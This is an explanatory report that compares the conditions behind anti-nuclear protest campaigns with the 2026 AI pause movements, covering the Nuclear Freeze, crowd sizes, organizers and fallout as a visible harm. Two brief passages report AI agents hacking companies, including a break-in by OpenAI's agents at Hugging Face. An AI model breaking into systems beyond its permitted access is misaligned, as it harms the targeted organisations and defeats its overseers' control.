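# Whether the conditions that empowered anti-nuclear protest exist for AI pause campaigns

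## What did anti-nuclear campaigns achieve, and what is credited for it?

Campaigns against nuclear weapons drew mass support in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s. Several historians credit them with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and to push President Ronald Reagan back toward arms control two decades later. In 2026, groups that want to stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took the US Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s as their model. How useful that model is to them depends on what made the nuclear campaigns effective and whether the same conditions exist for AI campaigns.

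Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to developing more capable frontier AI. A ban is a prohibition with no end date, usually on superintelligence. Pacing means slowing frontier AI development without halting it, which several AI company leaders proposed in September 2026. Public statements blur these terms. For example, *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published that month by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, describes those leaders as calling for a "pause."

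### Three waves of protest

Atomic scientists led the first wave, alongside pacifists, advocates of world government and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009). Some of the scientists had helped design the bomb, which let them foresee its consequences early, as the sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World*. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied political leaders and worked to educate the public. They wanted civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control abroad. International control briefly had official backing when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American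 dominance, according to a study reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The growing Cold War then persuaded officials that restraint was impractical, and the wave subsided.

Hydrogen bomb tests set off the second wave of protest in the late 1950s. The tests spread fallout, the radioactive material that falls from the air after a nuclear explosion, and showed how much devastation the new weapons could cause. New groups, including Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), concentrated on halting tests. Wittner gives them much of the credit for a testing moratorium agreed to by the American, British and Soviet governments, and for the 1963 treaty. The treaty gave the protesters less than they had asked for, because underground tests remained legal, and Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after it took effect.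 A later campaign against antiballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down other missiles, had a similar result. A treaty strictly limited those systems, but the rest of the arms race continued.

*Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) traces the third wave to events late in Jimmy Carter's presidency. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter then brought back draft registration, and a leaked presidential directive set out plans for "limited" and protracted nuclear war. Officials in the Reagan administration added to the alarm. One told a journalist that everybody would survive an attack if there were enough shovels to go around. In Europe hundreds of thousands of people marched against the new missiles. In the United States the defense analyst Randall Forsberg wrote a four-page call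 for a mutual US and Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Freeze campaign grew out of it.

The freeze campaign grew fast. In November 1980, a freeze proposition won in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts. In 1982, after a rally of nearly a million people in New York, freeze propositions won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. David Cortright, a peace scholar and longtime disarmament campaigner, writes for the Kroc Institute that more than 18 million people voted on the question that year and 60 percent said yes.

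The freeze never happened. The historian Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* recounts that the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983 and the Senate rejected it that November. NATO also put its new missiles into Europe. But the tone in Washington then changed, and negotiations and later treaties followed. Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms control treaty that earlier presidents negotiated, embraced a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and began the talks that produced the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Cortright credits with reducing weapons levels by about 80 percent. Cortright also credits a separate campaign with helping to shrink the MX missile program from 200 missiles to 50, and another with persuading Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests in 1992.

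### How the protest worked

Some people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but they usually get little attention. In August 2023, while a big-budget film about Robert Oppenheimer was in theaters, activists marched on the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen of them in the organizers' own photographs. Meyer attributes the occasional growth of such efforts into mass movements to what scholars call political opportunity, the circumstances outside a movement's control that make it more likely to succeed. Meyer argues that shifts in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall of protest than differences in tactics or slogans do.

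The sequence starts with a change in policy or technology, such as a new weapon, a newly recognized danger, or the failure of an arms control agreement. Around 1980, new missiles were on order, and the Senate had not ratified SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range weapons.

Such a change can split the people who normally run nuclear policy. In quiet times, factions of officials and experts disagree, but they keep the argument among themselves because each expects a hearing and trusts the others not to make a gross mistake. When one faction finds itself shut out, it seeks public support, which Meyer says suggests "less faith in democracy than desperation." Elite division is this kind of open disagreement among experts, officials or industry leaders, in which the losing side turns to the public. Meyer takes the idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who held that the losers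 in any political fight have an interest in bringing in new participants.

Once the argument is public, it has to become simple, because movements form around demands that fit on a placard. The easiest demand is "no." The nuclear freeze proposal had the further advantage of binding the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Governments had fended off earlier campaigns by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of a nuclear-armed enemy, and a freeze on both sides addressed that second fear.

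The government then makes a concession, such as opening talks, trimming a weapons program or changing its language. This falls well short of the demand but is often enough to end the wave of protest. Meyer argues that protest declines when institutions again appear able to manage the problem, not simply because people tire of the issue. On this account, the simple demand loses its urgency and a broad coalition becomes hard to hold together.

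Maar's research in Reagan's presidential library shows these last steps from the government's side. In April 1982 the aide Red Cavaney warned that totally neutralizing the movement would be "exceedingly difficult" and advised against deriding its supporters. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language." In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, which let the White House offer its own escape from nuclear danger. Congress conceded even less, authorizing money for the MX missile the week after the House passed its freeze resolution.

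Other accounts put more emphasis on campaigners' choices. Wittner argues that the test-ban and Freeze campaigns each had a common goal that the public could easily understand, which let many organizations pool their strength. Cortright lists mass participation, both achievable and visionary objectives, broad coalitions (with religious communities as an important ally), well-framed messages, and direct work in institutional politics. Laura Reed focuses on scientists, doctors and academic researchers, who used their expertise and professional standing to turn public concern into political pressure.

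If Meyer is right, even a well-run campaign fails in the wrong year, and anyone hoping to repeat the result would need to watch for a split among those in power. If Wittner and Cortright are right, organizers can build much of what they need. Both write as advocates, and Wittner's article ends by urging readers to join a disarmament group, which is some reason to favor Meyer where they disagree. The accounts are not far apart, though, because Meyer also thinks an opening is wasted unless organizers have kept their groups alive and are ready to use it.

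### How much credit the movements deserve

Political leaders seldom admit that protesters influenced them, especially on national security. Meyer therefore distrusts memoirs and interviews as evidence and looks instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, took a more systematic approach, combining a multivariate statistical analysis with case studies of US decisions during the Cold War. He found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Knopf argued that earlier research had often treated domestic politics only as a constraint on governments and had overlooked that activism can change what a government wants. His study is probably the best evidence that the movements mattered, but it concerns the decision to negotiate and provides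 little evidence about their effect on the content of the treaties.

Historians disagree about the 1980s in particular. Maar names J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among the scholars who argue against the Freeze's influence. Other writers, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan left nuclear policy largely to advisers who detested arms control, and that the administration reconsidered only when threatened with a backlash at the polls.

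The White House memos prove that there was alarm in the administration. They are more direct evidence of protest's effect on Reagan's rhetoric, which the aides were recommending he change, than of its effect on treaties that came years later. The timing also supports this distinction. As Cortright notes, the administration softened its language before the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985, so Gorbachev cannot explain that change, though he may explain a good deal of the treaties. A contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimated protest's influence at 20–40% for Reagan's shift and 5–15% for the international treaties that followed. These figures are guesses, but it seems right that protest influenced the rhetoric more than the treaties.

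Even with better archives, the causes of the campaigns' successes would be hard to separate, because the successes are few and most of their supposed causes were present together. For example, nobody can observe how the 1982 campaign would have fared without the churches, or with a demand that bound only one side. So if AI campaigners lack a condition that the nuclear campaigns had, that is a reason to doubt their chances only to the extent that there is evidence the condition mattered. For several conditions, that evidence is the judgment of one or two scholars.

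### The conditions

With that caution, the accounts yield seven conditions.

- The campaigns had numbers and organization: a mass following, a coalition that reached well past the usual activists, and groups that survived the quiet years.
- People could perceive the danger. In the 1950s they learned about fallout, and in the early 1980s they heard officials talk about fighting a nuclear war.
- Someone had the power to grant the demand. Meyer stresses how few people directly control nuclear weapons policy: state and local officials have no access to it, and judges and members of Congress usually have only indirect influence. That narrows the field, but it also tells a movement where to push.
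- The demand was simple, and it came with a first step that governments could negotiate and check.
- Elites were divided, and some of the dissenters were scientists or doctors whom the public trusted.
- Campaigners had an answer to the claim that the rival would not stop.
- Support crossed party lines. In California in 1982 the freeze proposition won by 52 percent to 48 in the same election that sent Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the US Senate. Meyer doubts that this would be as easy now, since one party's support for a cause is likely to produce the other party's opposition.

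The forum contributor who estimated protest's share of the credit also thought that AI protesters had few elite political allies for a pause, and expected them to raise public awareness rather than win a pause. The contributor made this judgment before September 2026, when heads of frontier AI companies proposed slowing down.

### The Freeze as a model for AI

In *Freeze AI!*, an article for *The Nation*, Garrison Lovely (2026) argues for copying the Freeze. Lovely grants that AI is in many ways unprecedented, including in how fast people have adopted it and how much companies are spending on it, but argues that stopping it doesn't require a new method. The Freeze began with a dry manifesto and a ballot question in three state senate districts. A little over two years after the manifesto appeared, the campaign had produced the largest protest in American history up to that time. Lovely credits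 a proposal that was simple, ambitious and bilateral. Forsberg had noticed that most people stayed away from campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and one-sided cuts. Much of the movement's later support came in reaction to Reagan's militarism, and the coalition grew to include retired admirals, labor unions, advocates of a balanced budget and the Catholic bishops. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely recalls doubting that anyone could stop the AI companies, but concluding that it was "ambitious, but eminently achievable" after studying how the movement turned Reagan around and watching public concern about AI grow.

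Campaigners have adopted this language. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* set a protest for October 20, 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now," with partners including the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and National Nurses United.

Lovely's history is a sound account of how to build a movement, but it is less reassuring about what a movement achieves. The Freeze campaign changed the direction of policy but never won a freeze. Supporters of arms control could accept that because every missile not built was a gain. Partial concessions are much less useful to campaigners who think a single superintelligent system could be fatal. Meyer's account suggests that a successful movement should expect partial concessions, followed by a loss of momentum.

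Writing from the right, Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, attacks the choice of the Freeze as a model. The article repeats the verdict of the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the Freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Krauthammer was criticizing the Freeze as a policy. Even if he was right, the movement could still have pushed Reagan toward negotiations, which is what AI campaigners want to imitate.

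Scholars of AI governance raise different objections. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the common criticisms of the comparison. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, and that software is hard to detect. They also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons from early on. Experts and governments, they say, do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima, and AI is developing quickly, in directions that are hard to predict.

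McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that many AI systems are easy to replicate once the first has been made, and that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programs were. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, objects to comparing AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It warns that the comparison may bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

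Hatz thinks the analogy is useful despite these differences. Nuclear history can supply concepts for thinking about rivalry, show what will not work for AI, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, even if the two technologies differ. The works Hatz reviewed also cover the early governance of new technologies, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, but not mass protest. An argument that AI cannot have its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, therefore does not settle whether a movement against AI could work as the test-ban campaign did.

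Some differences between nuclear weapons and AI still matter, however, and they add conditions that historians of the nuclear campaigns had little reason to list. People did not use nuclear weapons at home or at work, so apart from defense jobs, restraint took away nothing that voters would miss. Weapons makers built to government order, while AI companies have their own customers and revenue to defend. Campaigns that got governments to restrain a private industry are therefore a closer precedent than arms control. Nuclear campaigners could also point to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the AI systems that pause campaigners fear most have not yet been built.

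## How big and how well organized are the AI pause campaigns?

By December 2026, the largest protest for an AI pause had drawn about 1,000 people, by its organizers' count. The Nuclear Freeze rally in New York on June 12, 1982 drew nearly a million. Crowd estimates are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by counting errors. Still, the gap is a weaker guide to the future than it looks, because the Freeze had barely begun in 1980, two years before the rally.

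### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development. Two people attended the British chapter's first protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office that year, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs the chapter. PauseAI supporters protested in several parts of the world on October 21, 2023, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) advertised another protest for November 1 at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety.

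PauseAI has since become a federation of national chapters, while PauseAI US is a separate, independently run organization. The British chapter is probably the strongest at street protest, since London has hosted the largest AI protests of any city, but it is still very small. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, put its costs at about £100,000 a year, with no money in hand beyond June. In a reply to questions, Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

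The chapter has better access to politicians than one would expect from those numbers. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments, and that December it helped organize a parliamentary debate. Other efforts drew little interest. When it held a screening in Parliament of a documentary about AI legislation, two members of the House of Commons and one member of the House of Lords came.

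Many people who join have never campaigned before, which Miller considers a strength because it makes the group look less like the usual activists. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one volunteer, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put a degree on hold, believing that AI could cause human extinction within two years. PauseAI UK focuses its message on the dangers of future systems and uses politically neutral language.

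Pull the Plug began with a focus on the AI harms people already see. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded it in Britain at the end of 2025, according to *Scream if you want to move slower!* in the AI policy publication Transformer. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, so it is more an ally of the pause campaign than a part of it. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners can address both present harms and future catastrophe.

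In the United States, StopAI has been the most confrontational group, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In November 2025 OpenAI locked those offices down over a threat an activist had allegedly made. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of StopAI, and that both StopAI and PauseAI condemned violence. The incident intensified an older disagreement among people worried about AI, many of whom doubted the value of a mass campaign and preferred to quietly persuade officials and companies. Stop the AI Race, another group active in San Francisco, has since begun working with larger organizations.

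The most important of those groups is Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and leaders of national labor unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). They already knew how to organize and took up AI as a new cause, whereas PauseAI's founders were worried about AI and had to learn how to organize.

### Turnout in 2026

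On February 28, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer put the crowd at 300 at its peak, and PauseAI's press release (2026) gave "more than 300." Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterward. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by a volunteer who took part, gives "thousands," which no other count supports. Miller explains that organizers usually report the largest number present at any one moment, and that this crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once. A fair reading is 300 at a time and up to 500 over the day. PauseAI's protest the previous summer drew a few dozen people.

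The marchers came for many reasons. Picture-book illustrators feared for their work, several people talked about data centers and water, and one man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. Marchers who were asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not been following it, though Transformer's reporter had expected everyone to be discussing it. The organizers had evidently reached people who don't follow AI news.

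The next jump came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and news broke of AI agents hacking companies. PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street within about a week. Foot reports that "tens of thousands" of people signed up to the campaign over those days, but gives no source for the figure.

Irreplaceable's "Freeze AI Now" walkout followed on October 20, with rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Organizers in Boston expected students from seven universities and colleges, including Harvard and MIT, to gather at the Massachusetts State House, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). San Francisco may not have been typical, but even an average of 200 people per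 site would have brought the national total to only 10,000, about a hundredth of the 1982 rally. However, the walkout asked people to leave work or class on a Tuesday, while the 1982 rally took place on a Saturday.

Two more marches took place in London before the end of the year. On November 21, PauseAI supporters walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reported hundreds of participants in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a figure of around 1,000 and notes that PauseAI called it its largest rally to date. The news agency had no stake in the number, so "hundreds" is the safer figure, though a crowd of 900 would fit both accounts.

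On December 5, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led the March Against the Machines along a similar route. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026) also reports a turnout in the hundreds. It appeared in *Socialist Worker*, a newspaper that supports the marchers, so an undercount is unlikely. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where residents are fighting a planned data center, and a campaign against a data center in east London sent a speaker. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, and asked for democratic oversight and regulation of AI. Many of these marchers probably had no view on a pause, so counting them all as pause campaigners would overstate the size of the pause campaigns.

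Miller has described the British protests as doubling in size roughly every seven months, but warned against taking the exact number seriously. At that rate, the 300 marchers in February would have become about 700 by late November. The November crowd was close to that size, so it roughly matched the growth expected before Coxon became widely known. Growth looks faster if the February figure includes only PauseAI's supporters, because Pull the Plug supplied a large share of that crowd. Either way, the month in which the campaign led the news added hundreds of marchers at most.

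### What the Freeze borrowed

The Freeze could recruit its million people through existing organizations. When Forsberg's call for a halt to the arms race came out in 1980, it was backed by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, and two other established peace groups with religious roots, the Fellowship of Reconciliation and Clergy and Laity Concerned. A local peace center, Traprock, ran the ballot campaign in western Massachusetts. SANE still existed from the test-ban campaign, and Physicians for Social Responsibility, which dated from the same years, had recently become active again. Unions and the Catholic bishops joined as the campaign spread.

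Each brought something that a new group takes years to build. Churches had a congregation, a meeting hall and trusted clergy in almost every town. Unions had dues, members and experience in filling buses. Doctors and scientists could speak with authority about what a nuclear war would do. The peace groups had mailing lists, and organizers who had learned the work during the Vietnam War. The June 12 rally was also timed to a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on disarmament, which gave all these organizations a date to prepare for. Wittner had this kind of pooling in mind when he credited the Freeze's common goal.

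Irreplaceable tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park for the rally and that now it is their turn. It lists 18 partners for the walkout. Several are youth organizations, such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow. Others work on the environment (the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch), women's rights (Women's March, UltraViolet) or consumer protection (Public Citizen). One, National Nurses United, is a union. The list includes no churches, scientific societies or doctors' associations.

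Those absences matter because churches and professional bodies brought the Freeze people who did not otherwise go to protests, while Irreplaceable's partners mostly reach people who already do. The union link may be stronger than the partner list suggests, given who founded the group. The group has also had only two months to build a coalition, and the Freeze did not have the bishops that early either. Still, lending a name to a web page takes much less effort than sending members to a protest. The crowd outside OpenAI in San Francisco was only two dozen people, so the 18 partners cannot have sent many.

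### Can a small group absorb a surge?

Miller sketches a future in which a serious but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions of people in Britain. PauseAI UK immediately announces a protest, its volunteers spread the word, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. PauseAI's organizers do not expect to reach that many people by steady recruitment. Today's small group matters in this plan because it will already have a name, a demand and trained organizers when people look for something to join.

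Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, argues that shocking events mostly amplify existing movements, citing the Chernobyl disaster and the murder of George Floyd. But when those events happened, the movements they amplified were already far larger than PauseAI is now.

Johannes Ackva, who researches climate philanthropy, made this point in an online exchange about PauseAI. Ackva thought the mass protests against Stuttgart 21, a German railway station project, would probably not have happened without a long history of environmental protest in southern Germany. Ackva also said that the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant led to mass protests against nuclear power in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but to almost nothing in other countries, although the shock was the same.

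Ackva drew a hopeful conclusion from this, that a movement structure able to catalyze concern after an AI incident would be very valuable. The other person in the exchange was more doubtful, arguing that mass protests seldom begin as small ones that run for years, and that a group that hasn't grown for many months is unlikely to start growing. PauseAI UK's protests have grown, but it may not be a "structure" in Ackva's sense. A hundred reliable volunteers are much closer to what the countries with no protests had than to Germany's movement in 2011, which was decades old and had a place in national politics.

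The events of September 2026 partly tested both views. Suddenly frightened people did find PauseAI UK and sign up, but few of them went on to march. If "tens of thousands" meant even 20,000 people, the November march drew at most one in twenty of them. Irreplaceable, which could call on existing organizations, held events in 50 places within three months of its launch, though at least one was tiny. So far, the new groups have been good at signing people up, and campaigns using existing networks have been good at holding events in many places, but neither has drawn a large crowd. A resignation and some hacking were also a mild shock compared with Chernobyl, and a disaster that killed people might produce a different response.

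Organizing effort clearly affects turnout at the present scale. Miller had little time to organize the February 2025 protest, and it was unusually small. In Miller's experience, attendance always depends on how much work goes into organizing. This suggests that more staff would mean bigger crowds, but the evidence comes from protests of a few dozen to a few hundred people, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for crowds a thousand times larger.

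### What early size predicts

The Freeze went from its first ballot victories to the New York rally in 19 months. The size of its demonstrations in 1980 did not predict that growth, so the small AI marches of 2026 do not show that the pause campaigns will stay small.

Small crowds do not show that a pause campaign will grow, either, because a campaign that never grows can draw the same two dozen people as a mass movement in its early days. People remember the Freeze because it took off, but most small campaigns never do. An old movement can also draw a small crowd. The couple of dozen people who marched at Oak Ridge in 2023 belonged to a cause with decades of mass protest behind it.

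If crowds keep doubling every seven months, a crowd of 1,000 will need ten doublings, or until the autumn of 2032, to reach a million. A commenter on Miller's post extended the same trend to early 2029 and got about 10,000 marchers, a hundredth of the number in Miller's scenario. The commenter then multiplied three rough guesses to get 0.5%: a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a suitable warning disaster, and a 10% chance that the government responds as hoped. Miller objected that a disaster bad enough to bring out a million people would also make the government much more likely to act, and put the chance of such a disaster nearer 30%. Miller is right that the last two guesses are not independent. Correcting for that raises the estimate a good deal, but also makes it depend almost entirely on whether the disaster happens.

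The Freeze grew in jumps as organizations with their own members joined, rather than by doubling at a steady rate. A campaign can grow as much in two years this way as it would in six by recruiting individuals. In 1980, the better sign of the Freeze's prospects was its series of victories in town ballots, where established organizations did the work. For the AI campaigns, a national church or large union committing its own staff and money to a pause would be stronger evidence of a coming mass movement than another doubling of the crowd in London.

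## Does AI have a visible harm comparable to fallout?

By the end of 2026, AI had caused visible harms, but none had both of the features that made fallout so useful to the test-ban campaign. Fallout reached ordinary households, and it came directly from the explosions that campaigners wanted to stop. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 came from work that a pause would largely halt, but few people felt its effects at home. Data centers affect people's power bills and neighborhoods, but companies could fix most of what the neighbors complain about and keep developing frontier AI.

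### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb went off on a coral reef and threw up enormous amounts of radioactive debris. American forces had to evacuate 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel.

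The Japanese tuna boat Lucky Dragon was fishing 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had marked. Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026), a history of the episode, describes gritty white flakes falling on the boat for two hours, until enough settled that the crew left footprints on the deck. When the 23 men reached port two weeks later, they had burns and blisters, and their hair was falling out in clumps. The radioman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The cause of even this death was uncertain, since the National Security Archive attributes it to liver ailments that the radiation possibly made worse.

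The catch spread alarm further than the crew's injuries did. Merchants had already sold some of the fish when the biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki took a radiation meter to the fish market in Osaka. A normal fish gives 20 or 30 counts per minute, but one reading from the boat's tuna reached 60,000. Shoppers stopped buying fish, a main source of protein in Japan. Other boats kept bringing in radioactive catches, and by December the industry had dumped around a million pounds of fish. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations that the test made people realize they could encounter contamination in food, water and air, far from any target. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

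American officials played down the danger. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that developed US nuclear weapons, suggested that the boat must have strayed into the danger area, and privately suspected it of spying for the Soviet Union. But anyone with a Geiger counter could check the official assurances by testing fish for radiation, and Japanese scientists did so and told the newspapers.

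### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

In the United States, worry about fallout centered on milk. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. Rain and snow carried it onto pastures. Because it is chemically similar to calcium, it passed from soil into grass, from grass into cows, and from milk into children's bones, where it could cause cancer. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, estimated that about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk.

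The US Public Health Service tested milk supplying five cities and reported in 1958 that St. Louis had the highest levels of fallout. It added that drinking this milk for a lifetime would give a person only about a quarter of the safe exposure. Many physicists doubted that any exposure was safe, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), and more than 9,000 scientists had by then signed a petition against nuclear testing.

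Nobody knew how much strontium-90 children were absorbing, because researchers could only get bone from autopsies. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed using baby teeth. The crown of a front tooth forms before birth and in early infancy and then barely changes, so it records what the child's body absorbed at that time. Children lose these teeth at about seven, so a tooth that fell out in 1958 had formed around 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb tests. Researchers who wanted a baseline had to start collecting at once.

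The Committee for Nuclear Information, a St. Louis group of scientists and other residents, began collecting children's teeth that December. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, wanted 50,000 teeth a year. Schools, libraries and drugstores handed out forms, and each child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I gave my tooth to science." Volunteer dentists examined the teeth, and the staff sorted them by year and pooled them so that a laboratory would have enough material to measure. During one drive in 1960, the committee collected 10,000 teeth in a month.

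Louise Reiss's *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), published in *Science*, covered 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Reiss showed that teeth and bones growing in the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could test lost baby teeth instead of bone. Children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their teeth than children born in 1951. Mothers could not appreciably reduce a baby's uptake by breast-feeding instead of bottle-feeding.

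Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* measured strontium-90 in the front teeth of St. Louis children. Levels rose from 2.2 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium in children born in 1956 to 3.5 in those born in 1958, and peaked at 10.6 around the end of 1963. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the average child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 as one born in 1950.

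The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty, which is probably too generous. The evidence is that Reiss's husband, also a physician, presented the results to Congress in 1963, and that their son remembers Kennedy telephoning the house. Fallout in milk was already a national issue by 1956, when Adlai Stevenson raised it in a presidential campaign, two years before tooth collection began in St. Louis. The survey is better evidence of how families came to feel involved in nuclear testing than of why the treaty happened.

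The survey also never established that the children were ill, because the researchers measured exposure and did not follow up the children's health, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth*. Parents were reacting to rising levels, measured in their own children's bodies, of a substance that had not existed before nuclear explosions. An AI harm would therefore not need a large death toll to have fallout's political effect, but people would need to be able to detect it in their own lives and be confident about its source.

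### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists later worked out why hazards like this alarm people more than hazards that kill far more people. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarizes studies in which people rated dozens of activities and technologies on characteristics such as how new each one was and how much control they felt over it. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. The first, dread risk, is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

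Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had the highest dread scores. Fallout scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, since nobody could see it or refuse it, and any cancer would take years to appear. Nuclear war evoked as much dread as anything on the list but was more familiar, because people knew what a bomb does. Dread mattered more politically, since people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

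Recent research tends to put AI in the same region. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts US adults by how they weigh AI's risks and benefits, describes AI as a typical case of high novelty and low perceived control, though the study took this as a premise and did not measure it. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center provide some indirect support. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. If this were only nervousness about something new, it should fade with exposure. Opinions did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 as AI became more common in daily life, but one year is a short period for testing this.

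Human extinction seems to move people less than smaller dangers do, even though it ought to inspire as much dread as any risk could. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings about the future did not displace those worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

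Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own experience. These researchers work for advocacy and communications groups with an interest in finding messages that work, and reacting to a message is very different from attending a protest. Both studies also predate the events of 2026. Still, the third explanation fits the history of fallout well. In 1958, nuclear war was remote from daily life, but fallout was contaminating the milk people drank.

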